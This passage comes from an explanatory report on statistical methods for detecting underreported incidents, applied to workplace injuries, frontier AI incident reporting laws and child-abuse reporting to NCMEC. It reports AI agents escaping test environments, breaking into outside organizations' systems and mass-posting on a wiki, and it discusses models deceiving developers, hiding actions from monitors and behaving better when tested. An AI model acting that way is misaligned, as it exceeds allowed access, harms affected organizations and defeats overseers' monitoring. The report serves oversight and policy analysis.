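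An agency looking for underreporting doesn't need that much precision either. It needs only to distinguish a firm that reports half its injuries from one that reports all of them, which takes an expected count of about 25 if the firms are otherwise alike. At a rate of 1.0, that is 5 million hours, or 2,500 full-time workers for a year. Few firms are that large, but a firm with 500 workers would accumulate those hours in five years.

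Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the recordable rate and deaths, and argued that the two have different causes. If they are right, the case for the severity ratio is weaker.

### Shrinkage

When a firm has too little exposure for its own record to be reliable, a statistician can combine that record with what is known about its peers. This is called shrinkage, because it pulls extreme rates toward the average. With the gamma distribution above, the calculation is simple. The peer information counts as much as an extra 200 workers with 4 reports, so:

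estimated rate per 100 workers = (4 + reports) ÷ (2 + workers ÷ 100)

A site with 50 workers and no reports has an estimated rate of 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6, not far below the average of 2. A site with 2,000 workers and no reports has an estimated rate of 4 ÷ 22, or about 0.18. A list ranked by reported rates would tie the two sites at zero, but a list ranked by the shrunken estimates would put the large site at the bottom, far below the small one. Shrinkage also pulls high rates toward the average. A site with 50 workers and 3 reports has a reported rate of 6.0 and an estimated rate of 2.8.

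CDC uses shrinkage to rank American hospitals by infections. Its *Adjusted Ranking Metric (ARM)* explains that a hospital with no infections and little exposure moves toward the middle of the ranking. *NHSN ARM*, also from CDC, describes the statistical model, which adjusts low-volume hospitals more than high-volume ones. Because the adjusted count is an estimate, it can be a fraction but never zero.

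For an agency looking for underreporters, shrinkage mainly keeps small firms with low rates by chance from filling the inspection list. The large site's estimate of 0.18 is still only an estimate of its reported rate. Shrinkage also moves the estimate for a small firm that conceals every injury toward its peers' average, which makes the firm look less suspicious. The agency also needs enough peers to estimate the average and spread of their rates, and five or so firms are too few.

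### How often a flagged firm is concealing something

Suppose an agency has run its test and a firm has fallen below the cutoff. The agency may be tempted to reason that, because only 3 percent of honest firms file so few reports, there is a 97 percent chance that this one is dishonest. That is a mistake, because the answer also depends on how common concealment is. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability:

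chance that a flagged firm is concealing = concealing firms flagged ÷ all firms flagged

The table applies the rule to 1,000 firms, each with an expected count of 10 and a cutoff of 4 reports. It assumes that concealing firms leave out half their incidents. The last column lets the true rates of honest firms vary as in the gamma example, which raises the share of honest firms flagged from 3 to 17 percent.

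| Firms that conceal | Concealing firms flagged | Honest firms flagged | Flagged firms that conceal | Flagged firms that conceal, if true rates vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 4 | 29 | 13% | 3% |
| 50 (5%) | 22 | 28 | 44% | 14% |
| 200 (20%) | 88 | 23 | 79% | 43% |
| 500 (50%) | 220 | 15 | 94% | 75% |

If 5 percent of firms conceal half their incidents, more than half of the flagged firms are honest even in the favorable case. In the less favorable case, about six out of seven are honest. A flag can therefore justify checking a firm's records but not fining it.

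An agency can estimate how common concealment is by auditing firms at random, as Eastern Research Group proposed for mines. Suppose that 5 percent of firms conceal, so the odds that a given firm does are 1 to 19. A concealing firm is about 15 times as likely as an honest one to file 4 reports or fewer, so if a firm files that few, the odds rise to 15 to 19, or 44 percent. Independent evidence about the firm also helps. If inspectors had also found a kind of safety violation that is three times as common at concealing firms, regardless of how many reports they file, the odds would rise to 45 to 19, or 70 percent.

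When a firm has little exposure, a clean record is only weak evidence that it underreports. A firm that averages one incident a year will report nothing in 37 percent of years if it is honest and in 61 percent if it leaves out half its incidents. If the agency started with a 5 percent estimate that the firm conceals half its incidents, a year without reports would raise that estimate to only 8 percent. If the suspicion were instead that the firm never reports anything, the estimate would rise from 5 percent to only about 13 percent.

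## Frontier AI: what exposure measure could work

The largest AI developers serve hundreds of millions of people, but each can expect to file almost no incident reports in a typical year because current reporting laws define an incident very narrowly. To find underreporting, a regulator would need to count a wider class of incidents and divide the count by a measure of each developer's activity.

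### What developers must report

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves.
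2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
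4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior do not count.

The first three kinds require actual harm. If a thief copied a company's best model, the theft alone would not be reportable. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The fourth kind does not require harm, but the developer judges whether the risk has materially increased, much as a railroad judges whether an injury is work-related.

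| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A similar list | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the type | Duties apply since August 2025 |

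New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The European duty covers only the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary code of practice also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. European reports may therefore be more common than Californian ones.

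No official count of incidents is available yet for California. Companies report confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must produce anonymized, combined summaries each year from January 2027, so outsiders will not be able to calculate a rate for any one company. The state will have each company's reports, but to calculate a rate it would also need to know how much the company's models were used, which SB 53 does not require developers to disclose. The law also lets the state designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent. A developer that follows that rule need not report to California, so its count in the state's files could be zero however many incidents it had.

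### Expected counts under the current definitions

Suppose the whole industry averaged one critical safety incident every two years, spread evenly over five similar developers. Each developer would have an expected count of 0.1 incidents a year. A developer that reported every incident would still have none to report in about 90 percent of years, so a single year without reports would do little to distinguish it from one that concealed everything. A developer's record of zero incidents would become statistically significant at the 5 percent level only after 30 years.

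Events in 2026 show how much falls below the legal reporting threshold. In July, models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the state said this breach did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line) more than 80 times during testing.

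Eighty such events spread evenly from January to mid-November would come to about 23 per quarter. An expected count of about 25 is enough to catch 80 percent of firms that report half their incidents, if the firms are otherwise alike. A class of incidents this broad could therefore support a test within months, at least for a developer with as many events as OpenAI.

Several proposals would widen the class of incidents covered. In September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting report recommends expanded reporting, according to the governor's November announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI has asked for SB 53 to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its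 confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording would cover the Hugging Face breach but not a model that hides its mistakes from its own user.

A graded scale would cover both. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a research organization that tests AI models, scores each incident on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to avoid detection. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A regulator could require reports from the second tier up, which would exclude trivial cases that a company might use to pad its count. It could also compare the number of lower-tier and higher-tier reports, as an agency might compare sprains with amputations.

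The regulator would also have to define what counts as one incident. One of OpenAI's published reports covers 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. The Hugging Face breach involved about 17,600 recorded actions over five days. Each of these would be one incident if the regulator counted by common cause, as the Basel rules do for bank losses. If it counted every action, one bad week could add more incidents to a firm's total than years of ordinary operation.

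### Who found the 2026 incidents, and how late

Outsiders made some of the best-known events public, while the developers found others in their own logs months after they happened:

| Event | When it happened | Who found it or disclosed it | Delay before the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models under test reached the open internet | By May 26 | An OpenAI team noticed at the time | 3 months |
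| OpenAI models entered Hugging Face's systems | July 9–13 | Hugging Face disclosed it first | 3 days |
| Four further events at OpenAI | June | OpenAI, which learned of three of them in August or September | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organizations | From April | Anthropic | Up to about 4 months |

The first row comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, which describes a report in which OpenAI conceded that early signals could have led to an earlier response. The third comes from Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). For the fourth, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the evaluations back to April. According to KPBS, Meta has also said it found its systems breaking into places they should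 not have.

In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant wiki for software developers. Outside researchers made the episode public on September 4, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

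When an AI incident affects another organization's computers, both that organization and the developer can report it, just as a flight crew and a controller should both report some altitude errors. A regulator could collect reports from the affected organizations and check how many of those incidents the developer had also reported. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, although the state is required to review only the reports that developers send. This check would miss incidents in which an agent misbehaves only on the developer's own machines.

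In 2026, OpenAI took months to discover some events and months to publish others that it had discovered early. At least three of the six events it described in mid-September had come to its attention on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. A 15-day deadline like California's would shorten only the second delay, because it runs from the day of discovery. A developer that reviews few of its agents' logs discovers little, so it can file almost nothing without breaking the rule. Carmakers whose vehicles do not transmit crash data are in the same position under NHTSA's order.

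Delays in disclosure also make a rate too low if it is calculated too soon. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October had occurred in May or June. A regulator that calculated the company's second-quarter rate at the end of June would have had almost none of them. Regulators should count incidents by the date they happened and revise the figures for at least a year.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough measure of the share of the company's known incidents that had become public. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents when it had told investigators of more than 80. If so, the public record was at most about a third complete. The allegations are untested in court, the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no law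 required OpenAI to publish most of these events. In a statement to CBS News for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI called its effort to understand such behavior "extensive and transparent" and said every major laboratory had identified the same problem.

Comparing companies by published incidents alone can mislead, as METR's catalogue shows. Of its 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's and three from OpenAI's. By that count, Anthropic's agents would look seven times as prone to misconduct as OpenAI's, and those of Google and Meta would seem to have had no misconduct. The difference more likely arises because Anthropic describes such events in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. METR cautions that companies may have had much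 worse incidents that they did not report or did not catch.

### Seven measures of activity

For choosing an exposure measure, SB 53 contains a useful standard, although it applies it to something else. Each year the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definition of a frontier developer and consider whether outsiders can verify who meets it. An exposure figure should pass the same test. The table applies it to the main candidates:

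| Measure | Incidents it fits | Who has the figure | Outside check | Easy way to inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Misuse by the public | Developer | Subscription income, app-store data | Count dormant or duplicate accounts |
| Requests or tokens | Misuse, per attempt | Developer and resellers | Customers' bills | Count automated test traffic |
| Agent runs or agent-hours | Unsanctioned actions by agents | Developer, and customers for their own agents | Cloud records of when machines started and stopped | Leave idle agents running |
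| Tool actions | Break-ins, leaks, deleted data | Developer | Network logs | Count trivial steps, such as opening a file |
| Training compute | Incidents during training | Developer and the owner of the chips | Cloud and electricity bills | Include training in which the model cannot act |
| Evaluation runs | Incidents during testing | Developer and outside testers | Testers' own records | Run many short, easy tests |
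| Internal use | Loss of control before release | Developer | Compute left over after sales and training | Count employees' chats as agent work |

The number of users is a suitable exposure measure for misuse, such as someone asking for help with a weapon, because any user could misuse the model. The European AI Act already lets the Commission consider the number of registered users when it decides whether a model poses a systemic risk. But developers cannot count every user. A company that buys access to a model and builds it into its own product may appear to the developer as one customer but serve millions of people. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody knows how many people use it.

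**Requests and tokens.** Counting requests measures attempts instead of people, so a user who asks a thousand questions has more weight than one who asks two. Developers commonly charge by the token, a word fragment that a model reads or writes, so invoices are a good check on token counts. But token counts are a poor measure of how many opportunities there were for an incident. If a new model uses five times as many tokens to answer the same questions because it works through each problem at length first, its incident rate per token falls by 80 percent with no change in the number of incidents.

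**Agent runs and agent-hours.** Loss of control requires a model that can act, so the time agents spend working is a more natural measure than the number of people who chat with a model. Incident rates per run and per hour can differ, as rates per flight and per flight hour do for airlines. Hours are the better measure because one run may last two minutes and another two days. But the amount an agent does in an hour also varies, since a faster chip lets it do more in the same time. A developer can also run a thousand copies at once, which adds a thousand agent-hours in one hour of clock time.

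**Tool actions.** Counting tool actions avoids the problem of speed, since each command an agent runs or page it requests is one opportunity to do something unauthorized. Most actions are harmless, so the rate depends on which ones a company counts. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitoring service for customers that concentrates on consequential contexts, such as transferring or accessing sensitive data and making destructive changes. A regulator could count only actions of that sort, or only requests that leave the company's own network. Network equipment records those requests even if the agent's log is incomplete.

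Training compute is by far the hardest figure to fake, because chips cost money and use electricity. But it is the wrong measure for most purposes. SB 53's total combines a model's first training run, in which it mostly learns to predict text and can do nothing else, with later reinforcement learning, in which it may practice tasks with real tools. Only the later stage exposes anyone to an agent's actions. The lawsuit describes an agent that escaped its test environment during a training run in September, so the compute used for reinforcement learning with tools is a reasonable denominator for such events.

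**Evaluation runs.** An exposure measure should group evaluation runs by whether the model had tools, internet access and its normal safeguards. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test in which, according to OpenAI, the models operated "under reduced safeguards". One run of a hacking test without safeguards carries far more risk than one run of a geography quiz. If both counted equally, a developer could lower its incident rate by running more quizzes.

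**Internal use.** Developers use new models themselves before releasing them, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model with no public users. If that incident were divided by ChatGPT's users, OpenAI's rate would fall whenever the app became more popular, even if the company's testing had not changed. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and the incident form records whether the incident involved internal use. The state could collect agent-hours, a better measure of exposure, alongside the summaries, although this would probably require an amendment.

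Internal activity generates no customer invoices, but a developer's total compute sets an upper limit on it. Suppose cloud invoices show that a company rented 100 million chip-hours in a quarter. Customers used 60 million and training used 30 million, which leaves at most 10 million for testing and internal work. If an agent occupies about a quarter of a chip while it runs, the company cannot have had more than 40 million internal agent-hours, and a claim of 60 million would be false. This works best for a developer that rents its chips. A developer that owns its data centers keeps its own records, so the regulator would have to use electricity bills and chip purchases, which are much less exact.

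Someone also has to read the logs, and two California laws signed in 2026 could supply the people to do it. One sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law specifically addresses incident rates, but an auditor who already has access to a developer's records could verify its agent-hours with little extra work.

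### One pair of companies, two rankings

Take two invented developers with the following figures for a year:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 12 | 6 |
| Users | 600 million | 60 million |
| Agent-hours | 2 million | 6 million |
| Reports per 100 million users | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Reports per million agent-hours | 6.0 | 1.0 |

An agency looking for underreporting would inspect A if it used incidents per user, where A's rate is a fifth of B's, but B if it used incidents per agent-hour, where B's rate is a sixth of A's.

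Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. If the two companies had the same rate per user, A would file 12 or fewer of the 18 reports only about once in 250 years. If they had the same rate per agent-hour, B would file 6 or fewer about once in 4,000 years. An agency could get a statistically convincing result against either company by choosing whether to divide by users or agent-hours, so it should choose before it sees the reports.

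Sorting the reports by type resolves the conflict. Suppose 9 of A's reports concern misuse by the public and 3 concern agents that acted without authorization, while B has 1 of the first kind and 5 of the second:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse reports | 9 | 1 |
| Misuse reports expected from users | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss-of-control reports | 3 | 5 |
| Loss-of-control reports expected from agent-hours | 2 | 6 |

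When the expected counts use the two companies' combined rate for each type of incident, neither company stands out any more. A has many users and reports a lot of misuse, while B runs many agents and reports more agent incidents. If all 6 of B's reports had concerned misuse, its record of no agent incidents in 6 million agent-hours would have been worth investigating.

The agent-hours in this example have to include internal use. Suppose B used 5 million of its 6 million agent-hours for its own research and left them out. Its expected count of loss-of-control reports would drop sharply, and the 5 reports it filed would make it look dangerous. If it also left out the internal incidents, it would look ordinary.

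### Rates that already exist

Two published figures come close to an incident rate for agents. One is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent.

The other comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, in which an automated system reviews what the agents did. It covered tens of millions of runs over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation set off one at the highest level. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the rate of moderate alerts was between 11 and 50 per million runs.

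The first rate is more than a thousand times the second, but the models the institute tested were not necessarily a thousand times more dangerous. A test may give a model reasons and opportunities to overstep that ordinary coding work does not. The two figures also count different things. An alert means only that someone should look at what the agent did, as OpenAI's guidance to customers points out, and a monitor can miss real problems. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from employees who were trying to provoke the system, so the rate for ordinary work must be lower still. The monitoring covered coding agents, whereas the Hugging Face breach came out of a hacking evaluation. OpenAI said it had responded to its incidents by extending monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

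OpenAI also said that the monitor had caught every interaction that employees reported separately. Under the two-list formula used for mine injuries, complete overlap implies that the monitor missed nothing, but only if the two lists are independent, which is unlikely here. Employees tend to notice conspicuous misbehavior, which is also what a monitor catches most easily, so neither list is good evidence about agents that hide their actions well. METR found some reassurance. None of the agents in its catalogue had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if someone had applied it. However, the catalogue includes only incidents that someone caught, so it may omit agents that hid their actions better.

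Besides supplying a benchmark rate, outside tests could help a regulator find underreporting, because they measure how often a model misbehaves without relying on the developer's decision to report. Suppose two developers' models take unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of the same tests, but one developer reports 40 incidents per million internal runs and the other reports 8. The second developer may give its agents easier work or tighter restrictions, or it may report a share of its incidents one-fifth as large as the first developer's. At an 8 percent rate, about 300 test runs per model would yield about 25 unsanctioned actions, enough for a reasonably firm comparison.

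### Whether a rate can be stable when the models change

An agency can pool several years of a nursing home's injuries because lifting patients is much the same work each year. A frontier developer may replace its main model several times in that period, and the new model can do things the old one could not. The objection to pooling its incidents is that a rate measured on last year's models is a poor guide to this year's. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect incidents such as unauthorized access to become more frequent and more serious as capabilities improve.

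The events at OpenAI support the objection. In its August report on the July breach, the company wrote that the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach was trained to be more persistent than many others and to cooperate more with other agents. A rate based on earlier models would have predicted its incidents poorly. OpenAI then blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, which should lower the true rate, and at the same time extended its monitoring, which should raise the share of incidents it finds. Its reported rate could therefore rise or fall, and either would be consistent with a safer company.

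Comparing developers over the same few months accounts for a general rise in capability, but not for differences in when each developer reaches a given level of capability. Suppose the incident rate doubles with each new generation of models, and one developer is a generation behind the rest. Even if it reported every incident, its rate would be half its peers', the same as that of a frontier developer that concealed half its incidents. The comparison should therefore be between models with similar results on the same capability tests, which is difficult with so few developers.

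Finer measures of exposure also help. If a company cuts off internet access for most of its test runs, its overall incidents per run will fall, even if the rate among runs that still have access stays the same. Reporting agent-hours separately for each level of access would let the regulator see whether the rate had fallen within each level or only overall. Each level would have fewer incidents, though, so chance would affect its rate more.

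A short reporting period limits how much the models can change, and the wider class of incidents produces enough expected events to make a short period usable. If 25 loss-of-control events are expected in a quarter, that quarter's reports can support a test before the next model arrives. California's present definition would give an expected count of about 0.1 a year under the assumptions above, so a developer could replace its models dozens of times before a record of no reports became suspicious.

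## Frontier AI: comparing only a handful of developers

A regulator can calculate each developer's incident rate by dividing incidents by agent-hours, but it still has to decide what rate to expect. OSHA could compare a nursing home with thousands of others. Only about five companies train the most capable AI models, and their products, customers and safeguards differ.

### What goes wrong with five firms

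If five developers have the same exposure and the same true incident rate, and all of them report everything, each still has a one-in-five chance of filing the fewest reports, so coming last is weak evidence of underreporting. Coming last three years in a row is stronger evidence. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 125 for a given developer and 1 in 25 for any of the five. But a developer could also come last every year because its product is safer.

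A regulator learns more from the size of the gap than from the ranking, but false alarms add up even among five firms. A cutoff that wrongly flags an honest developer in 3 percent of years would flag at least one of five honest developers in about one year out of seven.

The expected count is unreliable because it comes from so few firms. If each of the five has 20 incidents in a year and one reports none, the average reported count drops to 16, which makes that firm's shortfall look smaller than it is. The regulator can correct this by comparing each developer only with the other four. It cannot correct for underreporting among those four, because it doesn't know which of them underreport. The table assumes that each developer has 20 incidents and that some report only half of them. The regulator sets its cutoff so that it wrongly questions at most 3 percent of honest firms.

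| Developers that report half | Expected count for one of them, from the other four | Chance that the regulator catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70% |
| 2 | 17.5 | 46% |
| 3 | 15 | 22% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 7% |
| 5 | 10 | 3% |

When all five firms report half their incidents, none stands out, and the remaining 3 percent is the false alarm rate. The other figures are slightly optimistic because the calculation treats the average of four firms as exact.

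Frontier developers probably don't share one incident rate. One may mostly run a chat app for the public, another may sell coding agents to businesses, and a third may publish its models' weights. To allow for such differences, the regulator needs to know how much honest developers' rates vary. If it estimates the standard deviation from five rates, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Shrinkage depends on the same estimate, so it doesn't solve the problem.

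### Platforms and the CyberTipline

The closest precedent is the US system for reporting online child sexual abuse material. A few companies file most of the reports, their products differ, and each decides how hard to look for the material. Companies must report suspected material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse, once they become aware of it. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of 15 technology firms' disclosures, explains that companies have no duty to scan for it.

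NCMEC's tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies had registered to file reports, but only about 300 filed any, and five of them filed more than 75 percent of the total.

In 2023 Apple filed 267 reports, Google 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. Google filed about 5,500 reports for each one from Apple. These figures come from *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*, in which the Attorney General's Office announced a consumer protection lawsuit filed in February 2026.

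The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a British charity, used police data to argue that Apple's count was too low. Police in England and Wales linked Apple's services to 337 recorded offenses involving child abuse images between April 2022 and March 2023, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Is Probably Undercounting CSAM in Its Internet Services*. That is more than Apple reported for the whole world in 2023, although England and Wales have under 1 percent of the world's population. The police figure is probably also too low, because police often don't record which platform an offender used. For 2023/24, NSPCC's *More than 100 child sexual abuse image crimes being recorded by police* (2025) gives 38,685 recorded offenses, but its breakdown by platform covers only 7,338.

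The police data are better evidence than the comparison with Google and Meta because they do not depend on another company's product or habits. They strongly suggest that Apple detects few of the offenses on its services, but not that it breaks the reporting law. Police may find images on a seized phone and learn that the owner sent them through iMessage, which Apple cannot read. If companies have to report only what they know about, Apple's reporting could be complete.

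Apple disputed the West Virginia claims, saying its safeguards protect minors while preserving users' privacy and security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple iCloud accused of failing to stop ‘child porn’*. It had planned in 2021 to scan photos on iPhones for known abuse images, but withdrew the plan after privacy advocates protested. heise's *iCloud* also objects to the comparison with Meta, because Meta runs open social networks while iCloud holds private files. Google is a better peer, since it too stores people's private photos. WhatsApp encrypts messages as iMessage does but files far more reports than Apple. Pixel Envy suggests this is because WhatsApp reviews messages that users report to it.

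Reports can also fall when a company changes its product or how it counts reports. Meta filed over 2.6 million reports in one quarter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. At that rate, it would file about a third of its 2023 total in a full year. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* attributes the worldwide fall in 2024 to Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages, and to "bundling", which combines related reports into one.

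### What the AI companies file

AI companies file reports with NCMEC too, and their counts differ just as widely:

| Company | Period | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 | Reports |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | Reports |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports |
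| Amazon | 2025 | 1,120,171 | Reports, before retractions |

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reported 74,559 pieces of content, about 122 times as many as Anthropic. A regulator using peer comparison would have questioned Anthropic. A year later, OpenAI filed only about 8 times as many reports, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic (2026). ChatGPT has many more users than Anthropic's Claude, which could explain a gap of that size but not why the gap narrowed so fast.

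A change in how Anthropic looks for the material explains part of the increase. In early 2025 it used only hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Later that year it added classifiers, software that can recognize images nobody has cataloged. But in early 2026 hash matching still produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports, and the classifier for new images produced only 2,018. Most of the increase therefore came from hash matching, perhaps because more people uploaded images or Anthropic scanned more of its service. The unit of counting also changed, but this probably had little effect if Anthropic's reports resemble OpenAI's, which contain about one piece of content each.

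Developers also count reports differently. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports. Google's *Transparency Report* counts a report once even if it contains several pieces of content.

Amazon's total came almost entirely from the data it collected to train its AI models. It scanned billions of items from the public web, then removed and reported all 1,098,047 possible matches. After human review, Amazon concluded that only 4,376 were abuse material and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. That left 26,500 reports for the year across all its services.

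Before Amazon explained its reports, they looked like evidence of a very large number of AI-generated images. The reporting form has one checkbox for generative AI, and companies tick it for several unrelated things, including real abuse images in training data, new images made with AI, and text prompts asking for such images. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford complained to NCMEC about this. According to her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, companies ticked the box on 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI.

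A company that reports too much distorts an average, just as one that reports nothing does. Suppose only five companies had filed those 485,000 reports. The average would be 97,000, and OpenAI would appear to underreport slightly. Without Amazon, the average of the other four would be about 26,000, and OpenAI's count would be nearly three times that.

The number of reports a firm files is also a poor measure of how useful they are. NCMEC could not work out where the offense took place from more than 10 percent of the industry's reports in 2025. It named 12 companies for which this was true of more than half their reports, including Amazon AI Services, the chatbot maker Character Technologies and xAI. In a statement reported by The Record, NCMEC said firms boast about how many reports they file without disclosing that millions lack basic information.

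In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned eight companies that had together filed 81 percent of the 2025 reports. According to the committee, NCMEC later told him that all eight had significantly improved their reporting. NCMEC and the senator read the reports and asked about the defects, without having to work out how many reports each company should have filed. A regulator can do the same with any number of firms.

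### Substitutes for a peer group

A regulator can compare one developer's incidents per agent-hour across quarters and models, and ask about sudden drops. If a developer filed 25 reports in one quarter and 10 in the next, with the same agent-hours, a fall that large would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time if the underlying rate had not changed. But new safeguards and changes in monitoring also move the rate. To measure the effect of a monitoring change, the regulator could require the developer to run the old and new systems side by side for a quarter and report what each one finds. Comparing a developer with its own past would still miss one that has concealed incidents from the start, because its history would show no drop.

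A regulator can also use outside tests to estimate how many incidents a developer should report, even when developers' models misbehave at different rates. Suppose auditors have checked one developer's logs thoroughly and found 40 incidents per million agent runs, and its model takes unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of a standard set of tests. If a second developer's model does so in 4 percent of the same tests, the regulator might expect 20 incidents per million runs, or 40 in 2 million runs. If the second developer reported only 12 in 2 million runs, the regulator would have reason to look at its logs. Halving the test rate may not halve the real rate, though, partly because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

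**Reports to different governments.** A serious incident at a developer that operates worldwide may require a report in California, New York and the European Union. If European officials have a report of a loss of control that injured someone and California has none, California can ask why. This comparison doesn't require an exposure figure or data from other developers, but it cannot catch a company that hides an incident from every government. The rules also differ, so a developer may lawfully report an incident to one government and not another.

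Figures reported to two governments can be hard to compare. Anthropic's first transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, covers certain features of Claude from May to December 2025, while its NCMEC figures cover half-years. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, written for the same law, covers the full year. Answers to one regulator's questions can still help explain another's counts. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), has required platforms to answer questions about child abuse since 2022. It found that Google Messages, Discord and Facebook Messenger had all introduced end-to-end encryption since then, which gives an innocent reason for fewer reports from them.

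Users, victims and staff can supply a second list of incidents to match against the developer's own. NCMEC received about 170,000 reports from the public in 2025, including more than 5,700 from victims, compared with 21.2 million from companies. For each platform, it could check how many of the incidents reported by the public also appear in the platform's filings. With enough overlap, the two-list formula used for mine injuries would give a rough total. The records would also need to show who found each item first. Amazon received 676 notifications from hotlines in 2025, confirmed that 595 concerned abuse material, and then reported that material to NCMEC. Without a record of who found each item first, anyone matching the lists afterward would find every confirmed case on both and conclude that Amazon had missed nothing.

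Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that some model developers give users no way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened. They recommend separate channels for the different groups likely to know of incidents. Because staff may fear punishment, they suggest a channel modeled on the US system in which pilots and others send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines. Staff are a more important source than users for incidents that never leave the developer's own machines.

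Reporting rates in other industries give only a loose idea of how complete AI reporting is likely to be. It could be as incomplete as American hospitals' reporting of harm to Medicare patients (14 percent) or nearly as complete as CSX's reporting of injuries (at most 91 percent). These figures are a reason to doubt that a new system catches nearly everything, but they cannot show which developer reports least.

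### Definitions, usage records and auditors

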